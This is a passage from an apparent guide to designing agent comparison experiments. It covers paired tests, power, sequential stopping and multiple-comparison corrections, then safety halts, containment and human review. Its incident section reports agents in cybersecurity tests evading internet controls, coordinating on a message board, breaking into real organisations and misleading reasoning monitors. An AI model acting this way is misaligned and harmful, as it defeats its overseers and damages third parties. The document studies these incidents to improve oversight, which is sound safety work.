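In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks, from prediction noise, which comes from variation between attempts at the same task, and criticises benchmarks that report only prediction noise. A thousand attempts at each of 200 tasks would give a very precise result for those tasks, but another 200 tasks might give a different result.

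This limits a useful rule for choosing the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the approximation

runs per arm = 16 × s² / g²,

where s is the standard deviation of scores between runs and g is the gap to detect. With the median s of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a 2-point gap needs 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap needs 36. Their own table gives the same numbers. But the calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so nine runs can establish a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, not on coding in general.

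Training seeds matter when the attribute changes how the agent learns. The invented example only adds a store of notes to a finished model, so it needs no new seeds. For attributes that need training, Phua's 20 agents per condition support a broader claim than Piefke and colleagues' single agent per noise level. Jarmak cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from identical systems. The test they used should have produced false positives 5% of the time, but it found a significant difference in up to 26% of comparisons.

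### Comparing the arms task by task

The totals of 118 and 102 passes in the invented example leave out how often the two arms agreed. Suppose that the 200 tasks came out like this:

| | Baseline passes | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory passes** | 90 | 28 |
| **Memory fails** | 12 | 70 |

A *discordant pair* is a task that one arm passes and the other fails, and there are 40 of them here. Let dᵢ be 1 if only the agent with memory passes task i, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is

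d̄ = (28 − 12)/200 = 0.08.

The square of dᵢ is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other task, so the variance of the differences is

v = (28 + 12)/200 − 0.08² = 0.1936.

The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move if the developer repeated the experiment with new tasks, is √(0.1936/200), or 3.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 8-point gain, from about 1.9 to 14.1 points.

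If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the arms as though they had done different tasks, the standard error would be

√[(0.59 × 0.41 + 0.51 × 0.49)/200] = 5.0 points,

and the interval would run from −1.7 to 17.7. The same attempts would then seem compatible with no gain at all. The paired interval is narrower because tasks that are hard for one arm tend to be hard for the other, and pairing removes that shared difficulty. In symbols, the variance of a difference is Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y), and the unpaired calculation leaves out the last term.

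*McNemar's test* checks whether the discordant pairs favour one arm more than chance would. If memory made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either arm, like a coin toss. The probability that 40 tosses split at least as unevenly as 28 to 12, in either direction, is about 0.017. This is the *p-value*, and by convention a result with p below 0.05 is statistically significant.

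Suppose the baseline passes 112 tasks at equal token budgets and the discordant pairs split 23 to 17. The gain is then 3 points, with an interval from about −3.2 to 9.2 and a p-value of 0.43. Running more tasks at unequal budgets would have given a more precise estimate, but of the attribute's effect mixed with the effect of the budget difference.

### How many tasks are enough

*Power* is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Experimenters often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of tasks is approximately

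n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where δ is the true difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Using the variances from the two invented comparisons,

for 8 points: 7.84 × 0.1936 / 0.08² ≈ 240 tasks

for 3 points: 7.84 × 0.1991 / 0.03² ≈ 1,730 tasks.

Solving for δ gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the experiment would reliably detect. With 200 tasks, it is about 8.7 points. The invented experiment had a 73% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points, which is tolerable, but only a 16% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points.

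Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 200 tasks, a gain must be about 6 points to count as significant. If the true gain is 3 points, every significant gain will therefore look at least twice as large as it really is.

The developer has to choose δ and estimate v before the main experiment. Jarmak recommends setting δ to the smallest gain that would change the decision. Calculating statistical power afterwards from the observed gain is circular, because a small observed gain always yields low power. Wang found that p(1 − p), where p is an agent's pass rate, approximates v well on many benchmarks. At a 50% pass rate, v is about 0.25, and detecting an 8-point gain takes about 310 tasks. A pilot with both arms can give a better estimate of v.

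Repeated attempts reduce only part of v. Miller's formula splits it as

v = ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₀²/K,

where K is the number of attempts per task in each arm, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances due to luck in a single attempt with and without the attribute, and ω² measures how much the attribute's true effect differs between tasks.

An easy way to estimate the luck is to run the baseline twice. Suppose the two runs disagree on 32 of the 200 tasks. That is 16%, so 2σ₀² = 0.16. If the other arm is equally erratic, luck accounts for 0.16 of the 0.199 in the equal-token comparison, which leaves 0.039 for ω². To detect a gain of 3 points on tasks of this kind, the developer would need:

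| Attempts per task in each arm | Tasks | Total attempts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,730 | about 1,730 |
| 4 | about 690 | about 2,760 |
| unlimited | about 340 | unlimited |

An attempt at a new task adds more power than a repeat of an old one, but repeats may be cheaper overall if people have to write and check every task. With only 200 tasks, no number of repeats would give 80% power for a claim that extends to similar tasks. If the claim covers only those 200 tasks, ω² no longer enters the calculation, and seven attempts per task in each arm would be enough.

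Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, so running each task several times often makes a comparison much more precise. For two models trained from the same starting point, data noise contributed a standard error about one-sixth as large as prediction noise did. Two agents that differ in one attribute may be as similar as those models were, but a memory that helps on some tasks and hurts on others would make the data noise variance, ω², large.

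In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The stated assumptions actually give about 12.8 and 6.8. Two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller uses.)

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when the calculation accounted for this grouping and 0.44 when it didn't. The remedy is to treat each group of related tasks, or all the attempts at one task, as a unit called a cluster. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans 864 attempts per arm, from 288 starting states in 144 tasks, but counts them as only 400 to 550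 independent ones, with a minimum detectable effect of 8 to 10 points. An earlier version gave 8 to 12 points for its smaller sets of tasks, but dropping one assumption about correlation raised that to roughly 20 or more. Experimenters should check how much a plan depends on such assumptions before paying for the runs.

### Why early looks mislead

Suppose the developer tests for significance after every 40 tasks and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. A useless memory then has five chances to look good through luck. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced looks:

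| Looks at the data, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Each look at the results reuses the data from earlier looks, so five looks raise the false positive rate to less than five times that of a single look. But with unlimited looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

The practice Pocock wrote about was common. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed their results while still running, and of the 38 for which the survey had an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none. Agent developers can fall into the same practice even more easily, since a dashboard may update the score after every attempt.

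### Fixed samples and planned looks

The simplest safeguard is a *fixed sample size*. The developer commits to 240 tasks and compares the arms once, when all the attempts are finished. They can still watch for crashes and overspending, as long as they don't use the running scores to decide whether to continue. The disadvantage is that they must pay for all 240 tasks even if it is clear after 100 that the memory helps a lot or not at all. A safety halt overrides this and any other rule about collecting data.

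A *group-sequential rule* allows a few planned looks but demands stronger evidence at each. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three well-known versions. For five equally spaced looks, an experimenter may stop and declare a difference if p is below these thresholds:

| Look | Share of tasks finished | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
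| 2 | 40% | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.0158 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.0158 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

The last column comes from a formula. At look k, the difference must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from zero.

A trial that uses Pocock's threshold can end with a non-significant result that would have been significant if the data had been analysed only once. In his example, a lymphoma trial with five analyses, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The final p-value was about 0.04, above the 0.0158 threshold, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

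Constant thresholds also need a larger maximum sample. To keep 80% power for the 8-point gain, the developer would need to plan for about 290 tasks with Pocock's thresholds, compared with about 250 with O'Brien–Fleming. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* also found that O'Brien–Fleming required only a small increase in the maximum sample, from 500 per arm to between 502 and 519 with one interim look, depending on the design.

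The drawback of O'Brien–Fleming is that it rarely allows stopping very early. After 50 of the 250 tasks, the developer would have about ten discordant pairs. If all ten favoured memory, p would be 0.002, which is low enough to stop under Pocock's threshold but not under the other two. Continuing is sensible for most comparisons of agents, because ten pairs give a poor estimate of the size of a gain.

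The looks at the data don't have to be equally spaced. With an *alpha-spending function*, the experimenter decides beforehand how much of the 5% false-positive risk to allow by each stage of data collection, then calculates the thresholds from the actual timing of the looks.

### A test that is valid at any time

An *always-valid method* lets the developer check the results after every task and stop at any point. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes methods based on e-values, which control false positives under any stopping rule. A developer can build such a test by betting imaginary money on the discordant pairs.

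The developer opens an account with a capital of 1 and bets 40% of the current capital on memory before each discordant pair. The capital is multiplied by 1.4 if only the agent with memory passes, and by 0.6 if only the baseline passes. When memory makes no difference, these outcomes are equally likely and the bet is fair, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second account, also starting at 1, bets on the baseline in the same way. The developer declares a difference if either account reaches 40, which keeps the total false-positive rate to at most 5%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses a similar pair of mirrored bets.

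This freedom requires more evidence. After the 28-to-12 split, the account that bets on memory would hold

1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹² ≈ 27.

The result wouldn't count unless the running value had reached 40 at some point, even though the ordinary test gave p = 0.017. By a rough calculation, if the true gain is 8 points, the method has a 50% chance of finishing within about 190 tasks and an 80% chance within about 330. A fixed sample needs 240 tasks.

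The final capital also depends on the stake. Forty per cent happens to be the best constant stake for a 28-to-12 split, but at 23 to 17 it would leave a capital of 0.39, because it is too large for such a small advantage. The developer may adjust the stake as results come in, as long as they set each bet before seeing its outcome.

Related tasks again need care because the bets are fair only if earlier results don't help predict the next one. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* therefore places its valid bets on the scores of whole independent episodes. The experiment also needs a maximum size. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that the sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945 may never reach a decision if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses.

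When the aim is to measure the gain rather than prove there is one, the developer can stop once the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian version of this rule for evaluating language models. In the invented example, narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 850 tasks. The interval's width depends very little on which arm is ahead, so the rule doesn't favour either arm. It requires the tasks to be in random order and the model to stay the same throughout the test. The proposal also relies on the principle that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever the stopping rule, but this doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate for a developer who stops at the first impressive lead.

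### Stopping because success is unlikely

An experimenter may also stop for *futility*, when the remaining data would probably not produce a significant result. Stopping for this reason can't create false positives, but it can lead the experimenter to discard a useful attribute. In the A/B testing simulations, simply stopping when interim results looked unpromising cut power well below the intended 80%.

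Suppose that after 100 of 240 tasks, the agent with memory and the baseline have each passed 10 tasks that the other failed. If the memory's true gain is 8 points, the agent with memory should pass about 11 more of the remaining 140 tasks than the baseline. It needs a final lead of about 14, so it still has roughly a one-in-three chance. If it had passed only 7 such tasks and the baseline 13, its chance would be about 5%. Under a rule to stop when this chance falls below 10%, the experiment would continue in the first case and end in the second.

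The developer should choose this limit beforehand and increase the sample size to make up for the lost power. Clinical trials can do this with *beta-spending functions*, which spread the permitted risk of missing a real effect over the interim analyses, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*.

### Testing several attributes

A developer who tests many attributes will eventually find one that seems to work. If five attributes have no effect and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with ten attributes it is 40%.

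The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but finds more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* has a looser goal, which is to keep the expected share of false findings among all the findings below 5%. It looks for the last p-value in the ordered list that is under its own threshold, and accepts that attribute and every one above it. Here are five invented results, including the original 8-point gain from memory:

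| Attribute | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Memory | 0.017 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Self-model | 0.028 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Summariser | 0.200 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Self-checking | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Only planning has a significant effect under Holm's method, while the first three attributes do under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is the looser procedure, so it suits a search for attributes worth a second experiment, and Holm's method suits a paper that claims each effect is real.

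The correction has to cover every comparison, not just the promising ones, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to all pairs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared five ways of organising agents, or ten pairs. Three pairs had 95% intervals from resampling the data that excluded zero, but an ordinary paired test gave them p-values of about 0.08, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005.

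Extra comparisons also increase the sample size needed. Detecting the 8-point gain at the Bonferroni level for five attributes takes about 350 tasks instead of 240. The developer can avoid this by naming memory as the single main comparison before the experiment and treating the others as exploratory. Sharing a baseline is also risky because one unlucky baseline run makes all five attributes look better than they are. These corrections remain valid in that case, but a fresh baseline run would be a better check than five comparisons with the same one.

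### When the result is unclear

The equal-token comparison gave a gain of 3 points with an interval from −3.2 to 9.2. This doesn't show that memory made no difference, because a gain of 9 points and a loss of 3 both fit the data. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), 21.4% of one agent's reports met experts' standards for acceptable work, compared with 9.5% for each of two others. Despite this large gap, paired tests on the 70 tasks that all three agents had completed found no detectable difference. The data neither confirm the ranking nor show that the agents are equally good.

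To claim that two arms perform about equally, an experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin within which any difference would be too small to matter, such as 3 points either way. They can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin (90% because the procedure makes two one-sided tests at the 5% level). For the equal-token result, this interval runs from about −2.2 to 8.2 points, so the developer can't claim equivalence. Even if the true difference were zero, they would need about 1,900 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

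*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its equivalence bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. A developer can make the second check by running the baseline against itself several times. If significant differences appear much more than 5% of the time, something in the set-up or the analysis is wrong, and a significant result for the memory would mean very little until the developer found the problem.

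## Keeping people in charge and halting the experiment

Before the first attempt, an experimenter has to decide who can order a safety halt and what will trigger it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Few experiments on memory or planning are as dangerous as those tests, but several of the mistakes behind the incidents were ordinary, such as an unchecked network connection or a warning that didn't reach the right person.

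### Three tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a test of how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, the agents got round the controls that separated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

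OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team repaired the service and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. The agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

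OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't run it on these evaluations. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

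OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six of those runs, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The earliest incident dated from April. A letter published by the office of US Representative Casar objects that the incidents went unnoticed for roughly three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

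Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models kept referring to a simulation in their written reasoning. But after re-running parts of the attempts with altered evidence, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. One model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from other points in the same attempt, so an experimenter can't rely on an agent to stop itself.

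The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

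Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's model Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages can't be treated as the models' natural rates of misconduct, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

| Test | Intended internet access | What went wrong | How the operator found out |
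|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none | agents got round the controls | a security alert, 11 days after the agents regained access |
| Anthropic | none | a connection was open by mistake | searches of old records, months later for the earliest cases |
| AISI | open | nothing limited what agents did with it | a network alert, three days after the first action |

Contact between attempts can also invalidate a comparison, even when it harms nobody. If a baseline agent can read what a memory agent left on a shared server, the baseline agent has a memory too. The experimenter therefore has to isolate attempts from each other as well as from the internet.

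### Preparing to halt

One named person needs the authority to halt both arms without asking anyone, and a deputy should have the same authority at night and on holidays. Ideally, neither has a deadline that depends on the result. Restarting should require more approval than halting, because a mistaken halt usually only delays the experiment. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within days of the July repairs, before the people in charge understood what had been happening. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

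In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include giving agents only the access their tasks require and sending all permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agent in the invented memory example needs the model, its task files and the store of notes, but not an email account or the developer's password. Both arms should have the same access apart from the store.

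The experimenter then has to check that the isolation works. A written description of the environment is not enough, since Anthropic and its partner both misunderstood theirs. A simple check is to try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment and confirm that this fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends verifying the set-up before every evaluation. It also recommends having the model look for weaknesses in the environment first, offline and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds a way out.

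The tasks need checking too. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable. An agent also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

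The prompt should state the limits as instructions. Anthropic suggests "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may treat real systems as part of a simulation, whereas the instruction still applies. But a prompt can't replace a barrier. AISI concludes that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

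The experimenter should also test the stop button beforehand, by starting a harmless attempt, ordering a halt and measuring how long the agent keeps acting. The test has to include any copies or background programs the agent has started, since these may continue after the main program ends. The halt should preserve the logs and the state of the environment for investigators. The button has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with full control of a machine could disable a button on it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which records a rejection but leaves the action possible, from an effective gate, which prevents the action. The test should therefore include a rejected action, to confirm that it doesn't happen.

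Finally, the experimenter can increase the attribute's strength or permissions in stages. The memory might start with notes that a person has checked. Next, the agent could write its own notes but lose them after each attempt, and later it could keep them. Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, and not treating good behaviour in one class as evidence about another. For example, an agent that has edited files safely for a month hasn't shown that it can send emails safely. The baseline should get each new permission at the same time as the other arm, so that the comparison is fair at every stage.

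A stage with no observed misbehavior is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If agents misbehave at the rate AISI saw, 10 runs in 122, a pilot of ten independent runs has a 43% chance of showing no misbehavior. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, six runs in 141,006, even 1,000 runs would show none about 96% of the time. A good record can justify moving to the next stage, but not removing the barriers.

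### Halting conditions that need no debate

A halting condition should refer to something that a log or an instrument can show, so that two people looking at the same record would agree. "The agent behaves suspiciously" fails this test. When a run is expensive and the results look promising, people will find innocent explanations for suspicious behaviour. These conditions leave less room for argument:

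| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A connection to any address that isn't on the approved list | halt both arms |
| Use of a password or key that the experimenter didn't issue | halt both arms |
| Any access to a decoy file that no task requires | halt both arms |
| Data passing between two attempts | halt both arms and check earlier attempts for contact |
| Monitoring or logging silent for more than 60 seconds | pause both arms until it works |
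| More than 20 actions waiting for approval | pause the agents until the reviewer catches up |
| A rejected action that takes place anyway | halt both arms and test the gate again |

The numbers are only examples, and a real experiment would set its own. If one arm triggers the halting condition, it makes sense to halt both, because they usually share machines and barriers. Halting both also prevents one arm from continuing alone under conditions that may have changed.

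The US agencies' definition of an incident is less suitable as a trigger for halting a run. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. People can argue about whether an action was significant. The definition also excludes actions that an attacker induced by feeding the agent malicious instructions. That exclusion is reasonable for classifying an incident afterwards, but during a run the experimenter should halt the agent before working out the cause.

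The evidence should come from records that the agent doesn't write. When Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning convinced them too that the environment was simulated. A network log would have recorded the connection regardless of what the model wrote.

Speeding up an agent leaves people less time to judge what it is doing. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that takes 1,500 actions an hour would take 750 in that time. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert, which was quick for people, but such an agent could take up to 1,500 more actions before being stopped. A fast agent therefore needs to be paused automatically, before staff spend the half-hour investigating.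 Anthropic's new monitor works this way in the company's evaluations. It blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The plan should also name someone to contact outsiders whom the agent has affected. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder writing for TechRadar complains that the agencies' practices neglect these people, and cites a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia 84 days later. He has an interest in selling protection to such organisations, but naming a contact in advance takes little effort.

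The agencies recommend confirming, before a restart, that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of the paused ones. Checking and improving the controls is a better basis for a restart than a period without further alerts, which might only mean that the monitoring doesn't work.

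### Reviewing an agent that outpaces its reviewer

Suppose a person can review 60 actions an hour, which is enough to check everything done by an agent that takes 30. An otherwise identical agent that is 50 times faster takes 1,500 actions an hour, so the same person can review only 4% of them.

The experimenter can respond in several ways. With *checkpoints*, the agent has to wait for approval before certain kinds of action, such as deleting files, spending money or sending messages. With *sampling*, the person reviews a random selection of actions. *Slowing* holds the agent to a pace that the reviewer can match. Suppose that 45 of the 1,500 actions are of kinds that need approval:

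| Method | Actions reviewed | Time for 1,500 actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 45 | about 1 hour 45 minutes | harmful actions that aren't on the list |
| Sampling | 60 | 1 hour | a single harmful action has a 96% chance of escaping review |
| Slowing to 60 an hour | 1,500 | 25 hours | delay, and a tired reviewer |

Checkpoints are the best of these for preventing known kinds of harm, because a person decides before the agent acts. They do little against an agent that causes harm through a series of individually harmless steps, or against actions nobody thought to list.

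Sampling is better for discovering unexpected habits. If an agent does something wrong 17 times in an hour, a 4% sample has an even chance of including at least one case, since 1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50. But finding no bad actions in a sample of 60 is compatible with there being about 70 among the 1,500. Reviewing the sample after the agent has acted also doesn't prevent any bad actions in it. The reviewer in the example could combine the two methods by approving the 45 listed actions and using the remaining 15 minutes to review 15 others chosen at random.

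Automatic monitors can filter records so that people can oversee more activity without having to review it faster. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million records, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, or 2%, for a model to review. Such a system can still overwhelm or mislead people. In separate work on its training environments, Anthropic found that flagged problems outpaced human review and that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. An experimenter can check for this by adding a few harmless but clearly forbidden actions to the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

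Slowing the agent allows the most complete review. If the environment pauses during review, this only makes the experiment take longer, but if the environment keeps running, it changes the agent's performance. In an experiment on acceleration, slowing the agent also removes the attribute being tested. The experimenter could then run the agent at full speed inside a sealed simulation and slow it only where its actions have real effects.

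A proposal on an online alignment forum takes slowing much further. It would run a very capable system slowly while preserving the quality of its thinking, so that less capable but faster overseers have time to follow it. The proposer doesn't claim slowness alone makes a system safe, because a system able to escape could still do so eventually. In a small trial, the proposer added delays to GPT-3.5 while it played the strategy game StarCraft II live against the easiest built-in opponent. GPT-3.5 won all ten games at normal speed and none when each answer took six times as long.

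The trial had no overseer, so it didn't test whether slowness makes supervision easier. Extra time also helps only a reviewer who is able to understand the action. A reviewer who can't tell whether a piece of code is safe after a minute may do better with an hour, but for some code no amount of time would be enough.

### Oversight as part of the experiment

A reviewer who rejects a bad action may prevent harm and also save an attempt that would have failed. Suppose a reviewer supervised both arms of the 200-task example and corrected mistakes in 24 of the memory agent's attempts and 8 of the baseline's. If half of the corrected attempts in each arm passed only because of the correction, the reviewer accounted for 12 of the memory agent's 118 passes and 4 of the baseline's 102. Without the corrections, the memory agent would have led by 106 to 98, so half of its original 16-pass lead came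 from the reviewer.

The lead of 16 is still the right figure for a company that will supervise its agents in the same way, as long as the company also counts the cost of the extra reviews. But the figure overstates how much memory helps an agent working alone. The experimenter has to state which of these claims the comparison is meant to support.

The rules for intervening must be the same in both arms. They should specify which actions need approval, what the reviewer can see, how long a review may take and what the reviewer can tell the agent. A reviewer who writes "rejected, because the customer's address is in the other file" helps the agent much more than one who writes only "rejected". Like graders, reviewers should not know which arm they are supervising, as far as the work allows, because knowing could bias their decisions.

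Two agents under identical rules can still get different amounts of human help. If each agent had one reviewer, the reviewers would check every action of the slow agent above but only 4% of the fast agent's. If the slow agent then passed more tasks, it might be because its reviewer had caught its mistakes. To isolate the effect of speed, the experimenter can have the same share of actions reviewed in both arms, or stop both agents at the same checkpoints.

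Automatic safeguards are also part of the treatment. OpenAI found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of its public product. If only one arm had those safeguards, the arms would differ greatly in conduct regardless of the added attribute. If the agents are still in training, the safeguards can also affect what they learn. Anthropic adapted its monitor for training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

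The log should include every intervention, with the time, the proposed action, the decision, the reviewer's exact words and the length of the wait. The number of interventions per attempt is a useful result because an attribute that halves the number of corrections may be worth having even if the pass rate stays the same.

The experimenter can also use the log to estimate how much the corrections helped. In a sealed simulation, the experimenter can save a copy of the agent and its environment just before a correction, then let the copy continue without the correction. Repeating this for a random sample of corrections shows how many attempts would have passed anyway. If the rejected action could affect anything real, the experimenter shouldn't run the copy and has to accept a less certain estimate.

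### Analysing halted attempts

Suppose that each arm attempts the same 100 tasks. The arm with the attribute has 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 safety halts. The baseline has 58 successes, 42 failures and no halts. The gain depends on how the experimenter treats the halts:

| Treatment of halts | With the attribute | Baseline | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 58 of 100 (58.0%) | 2.0 |
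| Exclude | 60 of 90 (66.7%) | 58 of 100 (58.0%) | 8.7 |
| Count as successes | 70 of 100 (70.0%) | 58 of 100 (58.0%) | 12.0 |

If the claim is about how often the agent finishes its work within the safety rules, the answer is 2 points, because a halted attempt counts as unfinished. This is the sensible main result for anyone who would enforce the same rules in practice. The results table still needs a separate column for halts.

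A researcher may instead want to know how the attribute affects skill at the task, apart from safety. Nobody knows how the 10 halted attempts would have ended, so without further assumptions the gain in skill could be anywhere from 2 points, if all of them would have failed, to 12, if all would have succeeded. Excluding the halted attempts, like leaving out METR's cheating attempts, is neutral only if the excluded attempts are typical of the rest. They probably aren't, since agents may be more likely to break rules when a task is hard.

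The exclusion in the table is also faulty because it removes 10 tasks from only one arm. If the experimenter removes the same tasks from both, the result depends on how the baseline did on them. If the baseline passed 3 of the 10, it has 55 passes on the remaining 90 tasks, or 61.1%, and the gain is 5.6 points. If it passed 8, it has 50 passes and the gain is 11.1 points.

The halts may be the clearest finding in this experiment. A gain of 2 points on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance, but if the attribute made no difference to halts, all ten would fall in the same arm only about 0.2% of the time. That figure holds only if the attempts were independent. If nine agents used something that another agent left behind, as happened on a smaller scale in AISI's test, the ten halts are closer to a single event.

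Halting the whole experiment also interrupts attempts in which the agent did nothing wrong. These need their own label and a rerun from the starting state. Otherwise a baseline attempt could count as a safety failure because of something an agent in the other arm did. An attempt that had contact with the offending agent also needs a rerun, even if it had already passed. If an investigation finds that a broken monitor caused the halt, the attempt can count as an infrastructure failure. Someone who doesn't know which arm the attempt belongs to or the running score should make that decision.

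The experimenter may change the conditions before resuming a halted experiment. Suppose the experimenter removes internet access when the memory agent has finished 70 tasks and the baseline 50. The memory agent will then have attempted more of its tasks with internet access than the baseline, which could skew the comparison. Restarting both arms from the first task avoids this problem. If that costs too much, the experimenter can compare the arms separately before and after the change, using only the tasks that both arms attempted under the same conditions.

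### Attributes that some theories link to consciousness

Some attributes raise a question about the agent's own welfare. Certain theories connect a self-model or a global workspace, like those in Phua's experiments, with consciousness. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed rules for such work in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They argue that it may soon become possible to build conscious systems, and that developers could do so unintentionally. They therefore want organisations, including those that don't study consciousness, to make public, voluntary commitments.

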